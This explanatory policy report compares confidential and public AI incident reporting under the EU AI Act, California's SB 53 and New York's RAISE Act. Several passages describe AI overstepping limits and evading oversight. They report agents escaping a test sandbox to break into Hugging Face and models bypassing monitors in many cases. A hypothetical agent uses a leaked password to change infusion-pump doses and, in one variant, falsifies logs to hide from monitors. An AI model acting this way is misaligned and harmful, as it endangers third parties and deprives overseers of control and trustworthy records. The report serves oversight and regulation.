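# Confidential reporting to regulators versus public disclosure in AI incident laws

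## What is an incident report, and who can be allowed to see it?

An AI incident report is an account of an event in which an AI system did harm or came close to it. Someone who knows about the event, usually the company that built the system, sends the report to a body with some responsibility for preventing similar events. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants have filed incident reports for decades, but the legal duty is new for AI companies. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, counted only four jurisdictions that had written such a duty for general-purpose AI by November 2025: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. New York has since passed its own law, the RAISE Act. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) has 105 entries on serious incident reporting in places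 such as Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom, and 78 of them record no rule.

CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, distinguishes voluntary reporting from mandatory reporting, in which regulations require organizations to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency. The EU, California and New York have mandatory reporting laws. For the most part, these laws require a company to tell an authority but don't require anyone to tell the public. A confidential report is one that the law requires a company to send to an authority and protects from general release, though the authority may pass it to named others. Public disclosure means making an incident's facts available to anyone, whether the firm, the authority or a third party such as a newspaper does so.

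### What counts as an incident

In a hypothetical case, a developer in Oakland assigns an AI agent (a program that takes actions on computers by itself) to tidy up some warehouse software. The agent finds a password that somebody left in a public code library and uses it to enter the ordering system of a company that supplies infusion pumps to hospitals. There it changes the dose settings on forty pumps awaiting delivery. A technician at the supplier notices the wrong settings the next morning, before any pump leaves the building, and no patient is harmed.

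Safety researchers call this a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim use "incident" for both near misses and harmful events, and "issue" for a flaw that has not yet led to any event. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, also accepts near misses. But the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* reserves "AI incidents" for actual harms and calls potential dangers "AI hazards", so the pump case would be a hazard.

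Legislators have mostly followed the OECD in defining incidents by harm that has already happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the legal definitions and found that the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, defines a "serious incident" this way. California's SB 53, the 2025 law on the most advanced models, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require death, injury or some other realized harm. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. New York adopted California's definition.

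The pump case would therefore most likely go unreported under all three laws. If the agent had also falsified its logs to hide its actions from the company's monitors, SB 53 might apply, though lawyers could dispute whether an incident involving forty pumps meant a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

If AI resembles other fields, excluding near misses from incident reports would leave out most of the events people could learn from. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Nobody knows yet whether AI incidents follow the same proportions.

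Under SB 53, a frontier developer is a company that has trained, or has begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). A *large* frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. A regulator is a public body that can make binding rules for an industry and punish those who break them. Some bodies that receive incident reports are not regulators.

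The California Public Records Act requires state and local agencies to let the public inspect their records unless an exemption applies, according to the legislative digest of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1455* (2017). SB 53 creates an exemption for critical safety incident reports, so a journalist who asks the state for one has no right to a copy. The exemption does not stop the company from publishing the same facts itself.

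### The four choices in a reporting law

Anyone who drafts a reporting law has to decide how serious an event must be to require a report, how quickly the company must file it, who receives it, and whether any of it is later made public.

The reporting threshold has the most influence on what the authority learns. If legislators set it too low, officials receive too many trivial reports. If they leave it vague, companies exploit the gaps. Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers, faced with unclear rules about which defect documents they had to give the US road-safety regulator, denied that the problems were safety-related. One manufacturer later issued a voluntary recall for the same problems. Wei and Heim also cite a study of US data-breach laws. Where a state exempted breaches of encrypted data, companies did not report thefts in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. Consumer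 complaints about breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. In California, advocates of tighter regulation want a lower threshold, which would cover the AI-driven hackings of 2026, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Europe's data-protection law, the GDPR, allows 72 hours for data breaches. In November 2026 a panel that Governor Gavin Newsom had convened recommended cutting California's 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Because a company knows very little after two days, Wei and Heim propose phased reporting, in which the company sends a brief first notice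 so that officials can decide whether they need to act, and fills in causes later. SB 53 already lets developers amend a report.

The audience is the choice that most of the argument about confidentiality concerns, and the next part of this section goes through the candidates.

The public may later see nothing, a full account once the danger has passed, or an aggregated report, which combines many incidents into totals without naming the firms. SB 53 requires an aggregated report. From January 2027, the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or Cal OES, must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. When incidents are few, aggregation may not hide which firms were involved. A category for "agents that tampered with medical equipment" would contain one entry, and people in the pump industry would know which firm it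 came from. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends categories broad enough that each holds a sufficient number of reports.

A reporting law usually also sets a penalty for failing to report. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* describes mature regimes outside AI as specifying together who receives a report, when it is due and what happens if it isn't made. The GDPR, for example, names an authority and provides for fines. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation against a large developer that fails to report.

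### Who might see the report

The narrowest audience for an incident report is the firm itself, often only one team within it. Mother Jones' *AI companies say they're investigating tens of thousands of rogue bot incidents* (September 2026) relayed an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models had bypassed monitors and guardrails. Axios's sources said most of the results were not public and were not known to have caused tangible harm.

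The kind of authority that receives reports affects what people tell it. Wei and Heim argue that people trust a body that cannot punish them, and that regulators sometimes have reason not to invite reports that would make their own supervision look bad. In American aviation, NASA, which does not regulate airlines, therefore collects confidential safety reports for the Federal Aviation Administration, which does. Cal OES is an emergency-management office. An authority may also know much more than the public. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), when California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state said the company had admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly.

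Other domestic agencies may need the facts more than the recipient does. In the pump case, the federal regulator of medical devices would want to know at once. Under SB 53 (text reproduced by Counsel Stack), Cal OES or the attorney general "may transmit" reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. They are not required to share the reports. CalMatters (2025) noted that even the lawmakers' copies may be redacted.

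Foreign governments are not on that list. If the supplier also sells to hospitals in Canada, Canadian officials would have to hear of the incident from Washington, the company or the news. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi et al. (2026) expect many governments to want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders, but a report filed in California would not by itself reach them.

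The people or firms harmed are another audience, and they have the most immediate use for the information. The pump supplier needs to change its passwords today. SB 53's reporting section doesn't require anyone to tell the supplier, although other laws, such as those on data breaches, might. Companies can also do so voluntarily. OpenAI told CBS News that after its own incidents it had notified affected organizations and separately published its findings (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

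Rival developers are the people a firm most wants to hide its methods from, but they are also the most likely to have the same problem. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote to guide the state's legislation, notes that a jailbreak (an input that gets past a model's safeguards) for one language model often works on many others. If the Oakland agent searched for stray passwords because of a common training method, other companies may soon have similar incidents. Antitrust law makes it harder to warn them because it restricts what competitors may tell each other.

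The widest audience is the public, which includes journalists, academic researchers, voters and anyone who wants to copy what the agent did.

These audiences are not strictly nested. A supplier can know about an incident when the governor does not, and journalists can learn of it before either of them.

### What each side of the trade-off offers

Confidentiality may bring earlier and franker reports. A company that expects its report to be used in a lawsuit or covered in the news has reason to wait and have lawyers review it first. Wei and Heim found that individuals and companies commonly give legal uncertainty and fear of liability as top reasons for not reporting. *Beyond Predictable Paths* adds the fear of exposing intellectual property. The Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, used the same reasoning to propose a federal hub for AI incidents that would accept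 confidential reports and share sensitive system specifications only with government agencies. Security would be a reason for confidentiality even if every company were candid, because a full report on the pump case describes a working route into a medical supplier's computers.

Publishing incident reports may push the company to do better, warn people whom officials did not think to notify, and draw political attention. Legislators need to hear of a problem before they can act on it. The California Report argues that policy should often prioritize transparency toward the public, because citizens, journalists, academics and civil society are often the first to identify technological harms. The findings that open *California SB 53* (2025) state that reporting by developers in general should inform "the government and the public", but they name only the government as the audience for timely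 reports of critical safety incidents.

The choice between confidential reporting and public disclosure is less stark than it looks, partly because "confidential" can mean that outsiders will not read the report or that the recipient will not use it to punish the sender. A company that fears a fine gains little from secrecy if the report goes straight to the agency that imposes fines. SB 53's reporting section protects reports from outsiders but contains no promise about punishment, so it may not produce all the candor that aviation's no-blame schemes are said to produce.

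Some parts of an incident report are more sensitive than others. The California Report argues that general facts about a risk can usually be published without harming security, while details of a specific weakness should go first to those who can fix it. On trade secrets, it says that a firm loses very little by publishing what its competitors already know. It also argues that AI companies are so far from the best attainable balance that they could disclose more with little or no harm to security or competition. That judgment describes the industry as it stood in 2025, and it does not help much with the most sensitive details, such as the route into a supplier's system, where early disclosure helps attackers.

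### The raw report, the authority's conclusion and the public notice

People who argue about whether "the report" should be public are often talking about different documents.

The raw report is what the company sends. SB 53 requires it to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. In the pump case, if the doctored logs bring it within the law, the raw report might accurately describe a misconfigured agent, a quick shutdown and no injuries, yet leave out what matters most.

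The authority's conclusion is the judgment officials reach by combining the raw report with whatever else they know. Suppose an analyst at Cal OES has received similar reports from two other developers. She concludes that agents of this type routinely search for passwords and that hospital suppliers are in real danger. No company reported this, because none had enough information to see it. Her conclusion also contains no trade secrets.

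The public notice is what the authority or the company tells the public. It might be one sentence advising medical suppliers to replace any password that has ever appeared in public code. It need not name the developer or explain the method.

Each of these can be public while the others stay confidential. An agency can warn the public without releasing the raw report, publish thousands of raw reports without assessing them, or reach an alarming conclusion and not disclose it. Encouraging candor and protecting trade secrets are reasons to keep the raw report confidential, but they are much weaker reasons to withhold an official's own estimate of the danger.

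SB 53 treats the three unequally. Its public-records exemption covers the reports that companies submit but does not mention Cal OES's own analysis. Another exemption might protect that analysis. Cal OES must review developers' reports, but the reporting section does not require it to write down a conclusion or warn anyone. The closest thing to a public notice that the section requires is a yearly summary, which goes to the Legislature and the Governor. If the Oakland company filed its report just after one summary came out, the next would appear about a year later. It would not name the company and might not mention the pumps.

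## What must be reported under the EU AI Act, and who sees it?

The EU AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents, and a company's product determines which of them applies.

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products on sale comply with EU rules. A provider is the company that develops an AI product and supplies it under its own name. A system is high-risk if it has a use the Act lists as sensitive, such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts.

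Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's strictest category of model. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model is in this category if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the California threshold. These providers report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises model companies.

If the infusion pumps in the Oakland case had reached a hospital in Lyon and a patient had died of an overdose, Article 73 would not have applied, because tidying up warehouse software is not on the list of sensitive uses. If the agent ran on a model with systemic risk, the company that made the model would have had to report the death to the AI Office. If it ran on a smaller model, nobody would have had to report the death under the AI Act, although medical device laws might have required a report.

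### What makes an incident serious

Both duties depend on Article 3(49), which defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Because the disruption of infrastructure must be irreversible, an agent that shuts down a power grid for an afternoon has arguably not caused a serious incident unless the outage also leads to one of the other three harms.

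According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 treats an indirect causal link as enough to require a report. For example, if an AI system misreads a medical test and the patient is harmed only because a doctor acts on the error, the provider must still report it.

It is less clear how severe the harm must be. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) applies the Act's definition of a serious incident to the case of a German-language wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and no published account identified a breach of fundamental-rights law. Filling a dormant wiki with chatter also falls well short of serious harm to property.

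Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (September 2026) also describes it as unclear how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported. OpenAI had formally reported its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, but had filed nothing about RubyGems, a software registry that independent researchers said its agents had targeted. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI might be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly. That is plausible, but OpenAI also said it could not confirm that its agents had tried to exploit security flaws in the RubyGems case. If they had not, there may have been no harm to report, even under a broad interpretation.

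### Reports about high-risk systems

The provider of a high-risk system must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the report is generally due no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer (an organization that uses the system, such as a bank or a hospital) becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is roughly unlawful conduct that harms people in several member states.

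A provider that does not yet know the cause can file an incomplete report and complete it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule matters for AI because a routine update can overwrite the evidence. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

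Some deaths need not be reported under Article 73. When the AI is part of a medical device, the AI Act requires the provider to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and medical device law governs the reporting of other incidents. The same limit applies to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses if their providers already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. Counting everyone harmed by AI in Europe would therefore require combining several sets of reports.

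Reports under Article 73 are unlikely for some time. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027, to the listed sensitive uses and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products. According to the regulation's preamble, the postponement covers three sections of the Act's Chapter III, including the one that determines which systems are high-risk. That explanation does not mention Chapter IX, which contains Article 73. Read literally, Article 73 has applied since August 2, 2026, but to a category of systems that does not yet exist. In practice, only the Article 55 duty is now operating.

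Article 73 required the European Commission to issue guidance on reporting by August 2, 2025. The Commission published a draft that September, along with a reporting template, and held a consultation until November. The *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (European Commission, 2025) describes the reporting duty as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns, and as a way to hold providers accountable for their systems. The draft does not cover models with systemic risk.

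### Reports about models with systemic risk

Article 55(1)(c), as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* page reproduces it, requires providers to track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures". They must do this "without undue delay", but the Act doesn't specify a number of days.

Commitment 9 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which mostly match those in Article 73 of the Act. Independent experts drafted the Code under the Commission's supervision. Companies can choose whether to sign it, and under the Act, providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance.

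| Harm | Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Code of Practice (models with systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

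Signatories must also update the AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The Code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches covers cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), including cases in which the model copies itself out. Article 3(49) doesn't list breaches of this kind. The deadline implies that some of them count as serious incidents, but a code cannot widen the statutory definition, so a company could still argue that a given breach didn't qualify because it did no serious harm to anyone's health, rights or property.

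Companies have an incentive to argue this, because filing a report can look like confessing. The Code's signatories recognize, in one of its recitals, that "reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing". According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission takes the same position in the separate template it has published for models with systemic risk. This means that the AI Office should not treat the existence of a report as proof of a violation, but it does not rule out fines based on the facts in the report. Unlike American aviation, which separated the collector of reports from the enforcer, the EU has given both jobs to the AI Office.

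The Code goes further than the Act on near misses. Hennis points out that three of the Code's measures outside Commitment 9 refer to them. Signatories use near misses, among other information, to identify systemic risks. A pattern of near misses can oblige a company to reassess its whole safety framework or to update its Model Report, which explains why a model is safe enough to release. Signatories give their Model Reports to the AI Office. The original Oakland case, in which a technician caught the wrong settings in time, could therefore eventually reach the AI Office in an updated Model Report, though no deadline for incident reports would apply.

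### Where a report goes next

Under Article 73, a provider reports to the authority of the member state where the incident occurred. That authority must immediately notify the Commission, whether or not it has taken action. If the incident breached fundamental-rights obligations, the authority must also inform the national bodies that protect those rights, such as equality bodies and data-protection authorities. The Commission should therefore learn of incidents in every member state, but national authorities are not automatically told about incidents in other member states.

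The Omnibus created a different reporting route for some of the largest companies. When the same company or corporate group makes both a high-risk system and the general-purpose model underneath it, the provider will usually report to the AI Office instead. The AI Office must then promptly pass the relevant information to the authority of the member state where the provider or its legal representative is located.

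The country notified may not be the one where the harm occurred. Suppose an American company with a legal representative in Dublin sells a recruitment tool built on its own model, and the tool systematically rejects disabled applicants in Poland. The company reports to the AI Office in Brussels. The new provision requires the Office to tell the Irish market surveillance authority, but not the Polish one. The Office could tell the Polish authority anyway, and it would presumably have to inform the relevant rights bodies, because the provision carries over that part of Article 73. Under the ordinary procedure, the Polish authority would have been told first.

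Article 55 specifies even less about where reports go after they are filed. The provider reports to the AI Office "and, as appropriate, to national competent authorities", but the article does not specify who decides what is appropriate. Neither article requires anyone to tell the people harmed, the owner of a computer system that an agent broke into, or other developers whose models might behave the same way.

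Foreign regulators can receive a report only through Article 78, the Act's confidentiality article. It allows, but does not require, the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in third countries if they have agreed confidentiality arrangements that guarantee adequate protection.

### What stays secret

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps to apply the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. The European Commission's *Recital 167* page lists the main interests to be protected: intellectual property and trade secrets, the effective implementation of the Act, public and national security, the integrity of criminal and administrative proceedings, and classified information. Article 78 also covers source code, and Article 55 extends the same protection to anything model providers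 submit under that article.

An account of how an agent broke into a company's servers would affect most of these interests. But Article 78 expressly preserves officials' rights and obligations to exchange information and issue warnings.

Under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's access-to-documents law, EU citizens and residents, including journalists, have a right to documents that the Commission holds, including reports that companies sent to it. The Commission must refuse a request if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine public security, however strong the public interest in disclosure. It must release any part of a document that the exceptions do not cover.

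Someone who asked for OpenAI's report on Hugging Face would probably be refused while the AI Office was examining the case, and might get a heavily redacted copy later. California offers less, because SB 53 exempts company reports from the public-records law altogether. In the EU, a Commission official would have to justify withholding each part of the document, and the applicant could challenge the refusal in court. The chances would be somewhat better for the AI Office's own assessment of an incident, because the exception for internal deliberations applies only where disclosure would *seriously* undermine decision-making, and it too gives way to an overriding public interest. If only a national authority holds the document, that country's freedom-of-information law applies instead.

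Neither Article 73 nor Article 55 requires the Commission to publish anything, not even a yearly aggregated report like the one Cal OES must write. Under the EU's general law on market surveillance, an authority can still order a provider to alert users who are at risk, and the Omnibus gives the AI Office the same power over the systems it supervises. The AI Office's main powers over models include no equivalent. According to Mondaq, a legal publisher, authorities may in some cases publicize enforcement measures against a particular provider, which would tell the public about the company's violation, perhaps long after the incident.

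### Incidents during testing

Companies run their most dangerous evaluations before they release a model, and it is unclear whether the reporting duty covers them. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the Centre for European Policy, Küsters argues that the incident probably fell outside the Act's reporting regime. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. OpenAI's model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. Küsters also reads Article 55(1)(c) as a duty about models already on the market.

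Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) disagree in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, arguing that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable, but they share the worry that future incidents may not be.

The wording of Article 2(8) gives Küsters's argument strong initial support. Its last sentence denies the exemption to "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that phrase as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, such as a hospital pilot, to check that it complies with the rules. An agent that escapes from a simulated environment is not taking part in such a trial, even if it reaches real servers like Hugging Face's. That exception therefore does not restore the reporting duty.

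A better objection is that Article 2(8) exempts an activity. Running an evaluation is a testing activity, but it is much less natural to call a break-in at another company one, even if the break-in began with an evaluation. Küsters could reply that a duty to report a test's consequences is a way of regulating the test. The Act's text doesn't resolve this.

The rest of Article 55 is ambiguous too. Paragraph 1(b) requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of their models as well as from their release and use. The word "development" suggests that legislators wanted the Act to cover at least some of what happens before release. However, the reporting duty in paragraph 1(c) doesn't repeat it. The AI Office would argue that there was no need to, while the company would argue that the omission was deliberate.

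Whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion also depends on whether the duty attaches to the company or to each model separately. Paragraph 1(c) refers to "serious incidents" without requiring that they involve the model that made the company a provider. OpenAI already had models on the European market when the intrusion happened, so if the duty attaches to the company, it had to report an incident involving any of its models, subject to Article 2(8). A new developer with no models on the European market would not have to report an identical intrusion.

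Finally, a model may count as being on the market before its release. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model is placed on the market if its provider builds it into a system of its own and puts that system into service. There is an exception for purely internal uses, but not for models with systemic risk. A company therefore keeps the Article 2(8) exemption while it only tests an unreleased model, but may lose it once its engineers use the model in their work, at least if some of that work happens in the EU.

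Küsters is probably right about a model that has been used only for testing. Bastians and Herbosch's conclusion is easier to defend when the agents run on a model that is already on sale or in use inside the company. If so, the duty to report depends on facts that have little to do with how much damage the agents did. Küsters suggests that the Commission fix this through the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a dedicated mechanism for incidents in pre-market evaluations.

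OpenAI and Anthropic have not relied on the exemption to stay silent. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a Commission official who said both firms had told the Commission about their testing incidents before these became public. They may have thought the law required it, or that it was prudent when the Commission's enforcement powers were about to take effect.

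### What the Commission can do about it

Providers of models with systemic risk have had to report serious incidents since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the duty until August 2, 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the AI Office may now request information and documents from model providers, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require corrective measures. In serious cases, it may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office has said it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if those fail.

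The AI Office moved from dialogue to formal requests for information in less than a month, sending the first on August 29, according to Mondaq. One group of requests concerned model safety and security, external evaluations, and how companies monitor their models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Executive Vice-President, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other group went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

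A provider that ignores such a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to violations of Article 55, including a failure to report. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

The Omnibus allows AI Office staff to enter premises, copy records, seal rooms and question employees, but only in the EU and only when they are supervising AI *systems*. A company that runs its evaluations in San Francisco can expect written questions and requests for access to the model instead. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These staff will depend heavily on what the companies tell them.

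The Commission has therefore opened other channels. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* describes a whistleblower tool that lets engineers, contractors and compliance staff write to the AI Office and answer follow-up questions anonymously. Businesses that build products on another company's model can file a formal complaint if they suspect that the model's provider has broken its duties, including the duty to report incidents, but they have to give their names. Members of the public also have a complaints tool, but it does not accept complaints about the duties of model providers, so they cannot use it to report a suspicion that an AI company has concealed a serious incident involving its model.

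## What must be reported in California and New York, and who sees it?

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws require AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to a state office. Because New York adopted California's definition, the same events should be reportable in both states. The laws differ on how quickly a company must report, who may pass the report on, and what the receiving office can later require companies to publish.

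### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Two of the four kinds depend on the term "catastrophic risk". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting with "no meaningful human oversight" in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user.

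The first kind of incident is "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" that results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the complete weights of the most capable model in the United States, the developer would not have to report it to Cal OES under this heading unless someone was killed or injured as a result. The EU's Code of Practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting the same theft.

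The second kind is harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". This is the only kind for which property damage alone is enough, and on the most natural reading the damage has to exceed $1 billion. A fall in a company's share price does not count. The bar is arguably lower, though developers would presumably prefer the higher one. The term refers to a risk, so perhaps any harm that results from a sufficiently large risk qualifies, even if only three people happen to die.

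The third kind is loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury". The statute doesn't define loss of control. The injury doesn't have to be serious, so a broken wrist would count. If an agent ran another company's servers for a week without hurting anyone, the incident would not count under this category.

The fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls, is the only one that requires no harm. The deception must occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

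Journalists have sometimes described this category too broadly or left it out. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the duty as covering only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and adds that the law expressly excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running in July 2026. But the exclusion applies only to the fourth kind of incident, and only to evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. A test of how well a model can hack is not obviously one of those. The harder obstacle to reporting such a case is the requirement of increased catastrophic risk, which is met only if the particular deception made a disaster on the scale of 50 deaths more likely. The developer makes that judgment first, and if it decides the risk did not increase, Cal OES may never hear of the incident.

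The definition also leaves out most crimes that people commit with a model's help. Expert help from a model counts as a catastrophic risk only when the help is with a weapon of mass destruction. For a cyberattack, the model has to act without meaningful human oversight. If a gang used a frontier model to attack a hospital network and directed it at every step, the attack would probably not be a critical safety incident, no matter how many patients died. A press release from State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the California bill, gives "major cyber-attacks" as an example of what companies must report, but that is true of only some attacks.

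### Deadlines and the public channel

California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from "discovering" an incident, and the statute doesn't define discovery. Suppose an engineer at the Oakland company notices strange log entries on March 1, and the company's safety committee decides on March 20 that a model had escaped control and injured somebody. Cal OES could count the 15 days from March 1, while the company could count them from March 20.

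The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected that 15 days was too short. According to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for the Assembly floor vote, they argued that a company might not know all the facts by then and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. The law requires only a short statement, which the company can amend, so the objection has less force than it would against a law that required a full account of causes.

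When an incident poses an imminent danger, the company must send the 24-hour notice to whichever authority is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident", which might be a police department rather than Cal OES. *SB 53*, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of September 11, 2025, describes the 15-day rule as applying "unless" there is an imminent threat, in which case the company reports to law enforcement. This suggests that the 24-hour notice replaces the 15-day report. If so, Cal OES could miss the most urgent incidents, and its yearly summary would omit them. A careful company would notify both Cal OES and the other authority.

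The 24-hour duty also misses some imminent dangers, because it applies only to a *critical safety incident*, which must fit one of the four kinds. Suppose the forty infusion pumps with the wrong dose settings were already on a truck to a hospital. Patients would be in imminent danger, but nobody would have been injured. Unless the agent had also deceived its developer in the way the fourth kind describes, SB 53 would not require the company to notify anyone.

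These duties apply to every frontier developer, but SB 53 imposes civil penalties for failing to report only on large developers.

Members of the public can report incidents too. Cal OES must review reports from developers and "may" review those from the public. The victim of a break-in may notice it before the developer does. In the Oakland case, the pump supplier's technician could file a report the same morning, and Cal OES could learn of an incident that the developer had missed or preferred not to mention. Her report would be less useful if she didn't know which developer's agent was responsible, and she probably wouldn't know.

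### Summaries of risk from internal use

Cal OES also receives documents that may describe a danger before any incident happens. Large frontier developers must send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. Internal use includes, for example, a company's engineers giving an unreleased model access to the company's code and servers.

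The company must summarize its assessments, so the value of this duty depends on how many it makes and how honestly it makes them. It cannot simply skip them, because the law requires it to publish a safety framework that describes how it assesses the risks of internal use, and to comply with that framework.

The trade associations called the three-month schedule unnecessary and warned that Cal OES would have to protect the summaries from cybercriminals and foreign adversaries. The security concern is reasonable, since a file on the internal weaknesses of every leading AI company would be an attractive target. SB 53 requires Cal OES to limit access to staff with "a specific need to know the information".

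### Who can read a report in California

Cal OES or the attorney general may share an incident report with other state and federal officials after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. They can share the report even if they find such risks. But they have no deadline for deciding, and a cautious office could legally share no reports at all.

The power to share covers incident reports and reports from whistleblowers, who are employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not mention the summaries of risk from internal use, so a legislator might be able to read about an accident but have no clear way to get the earlier summary of that risk.

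The public-records exemption covers all three kinds of document and has no public-interest test like the EU's. It also seems to cover reports from members of the public, since it protects any report of a critical safety incident submitted under the section. If the pump supplier's technician filed one, a journalist could still interview her but couldn't get the report from the state through a public-records request.

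The reporting section does not stop Cal OES from warning hospitals about a danger it learns of from a report. Still, companies may expect more secrecy than the statute provides. SB 53 uses "confidentially" only for the summaries of internal risk, but on its reporting page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, Cal OES invites developers and the public to "confidentially submit" incident reports as well.

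The protection may also weaken when a report leaves the state. A federal agency's copy falls under the federal Freedom of Information Act, which California cannot amend, although that law has its own exemptions for trade secrets and security.

So far, the exemption's main practical effect has been that outsiders cannot tell whether the law is working. If Cal OES announces nothing, there may have been no qualifying incidents, companies may have reported incidents confidentially, or they may have broken the law by not reporting them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee and helped scrutinize the bill, said at a hearing in August 2026 that it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local.

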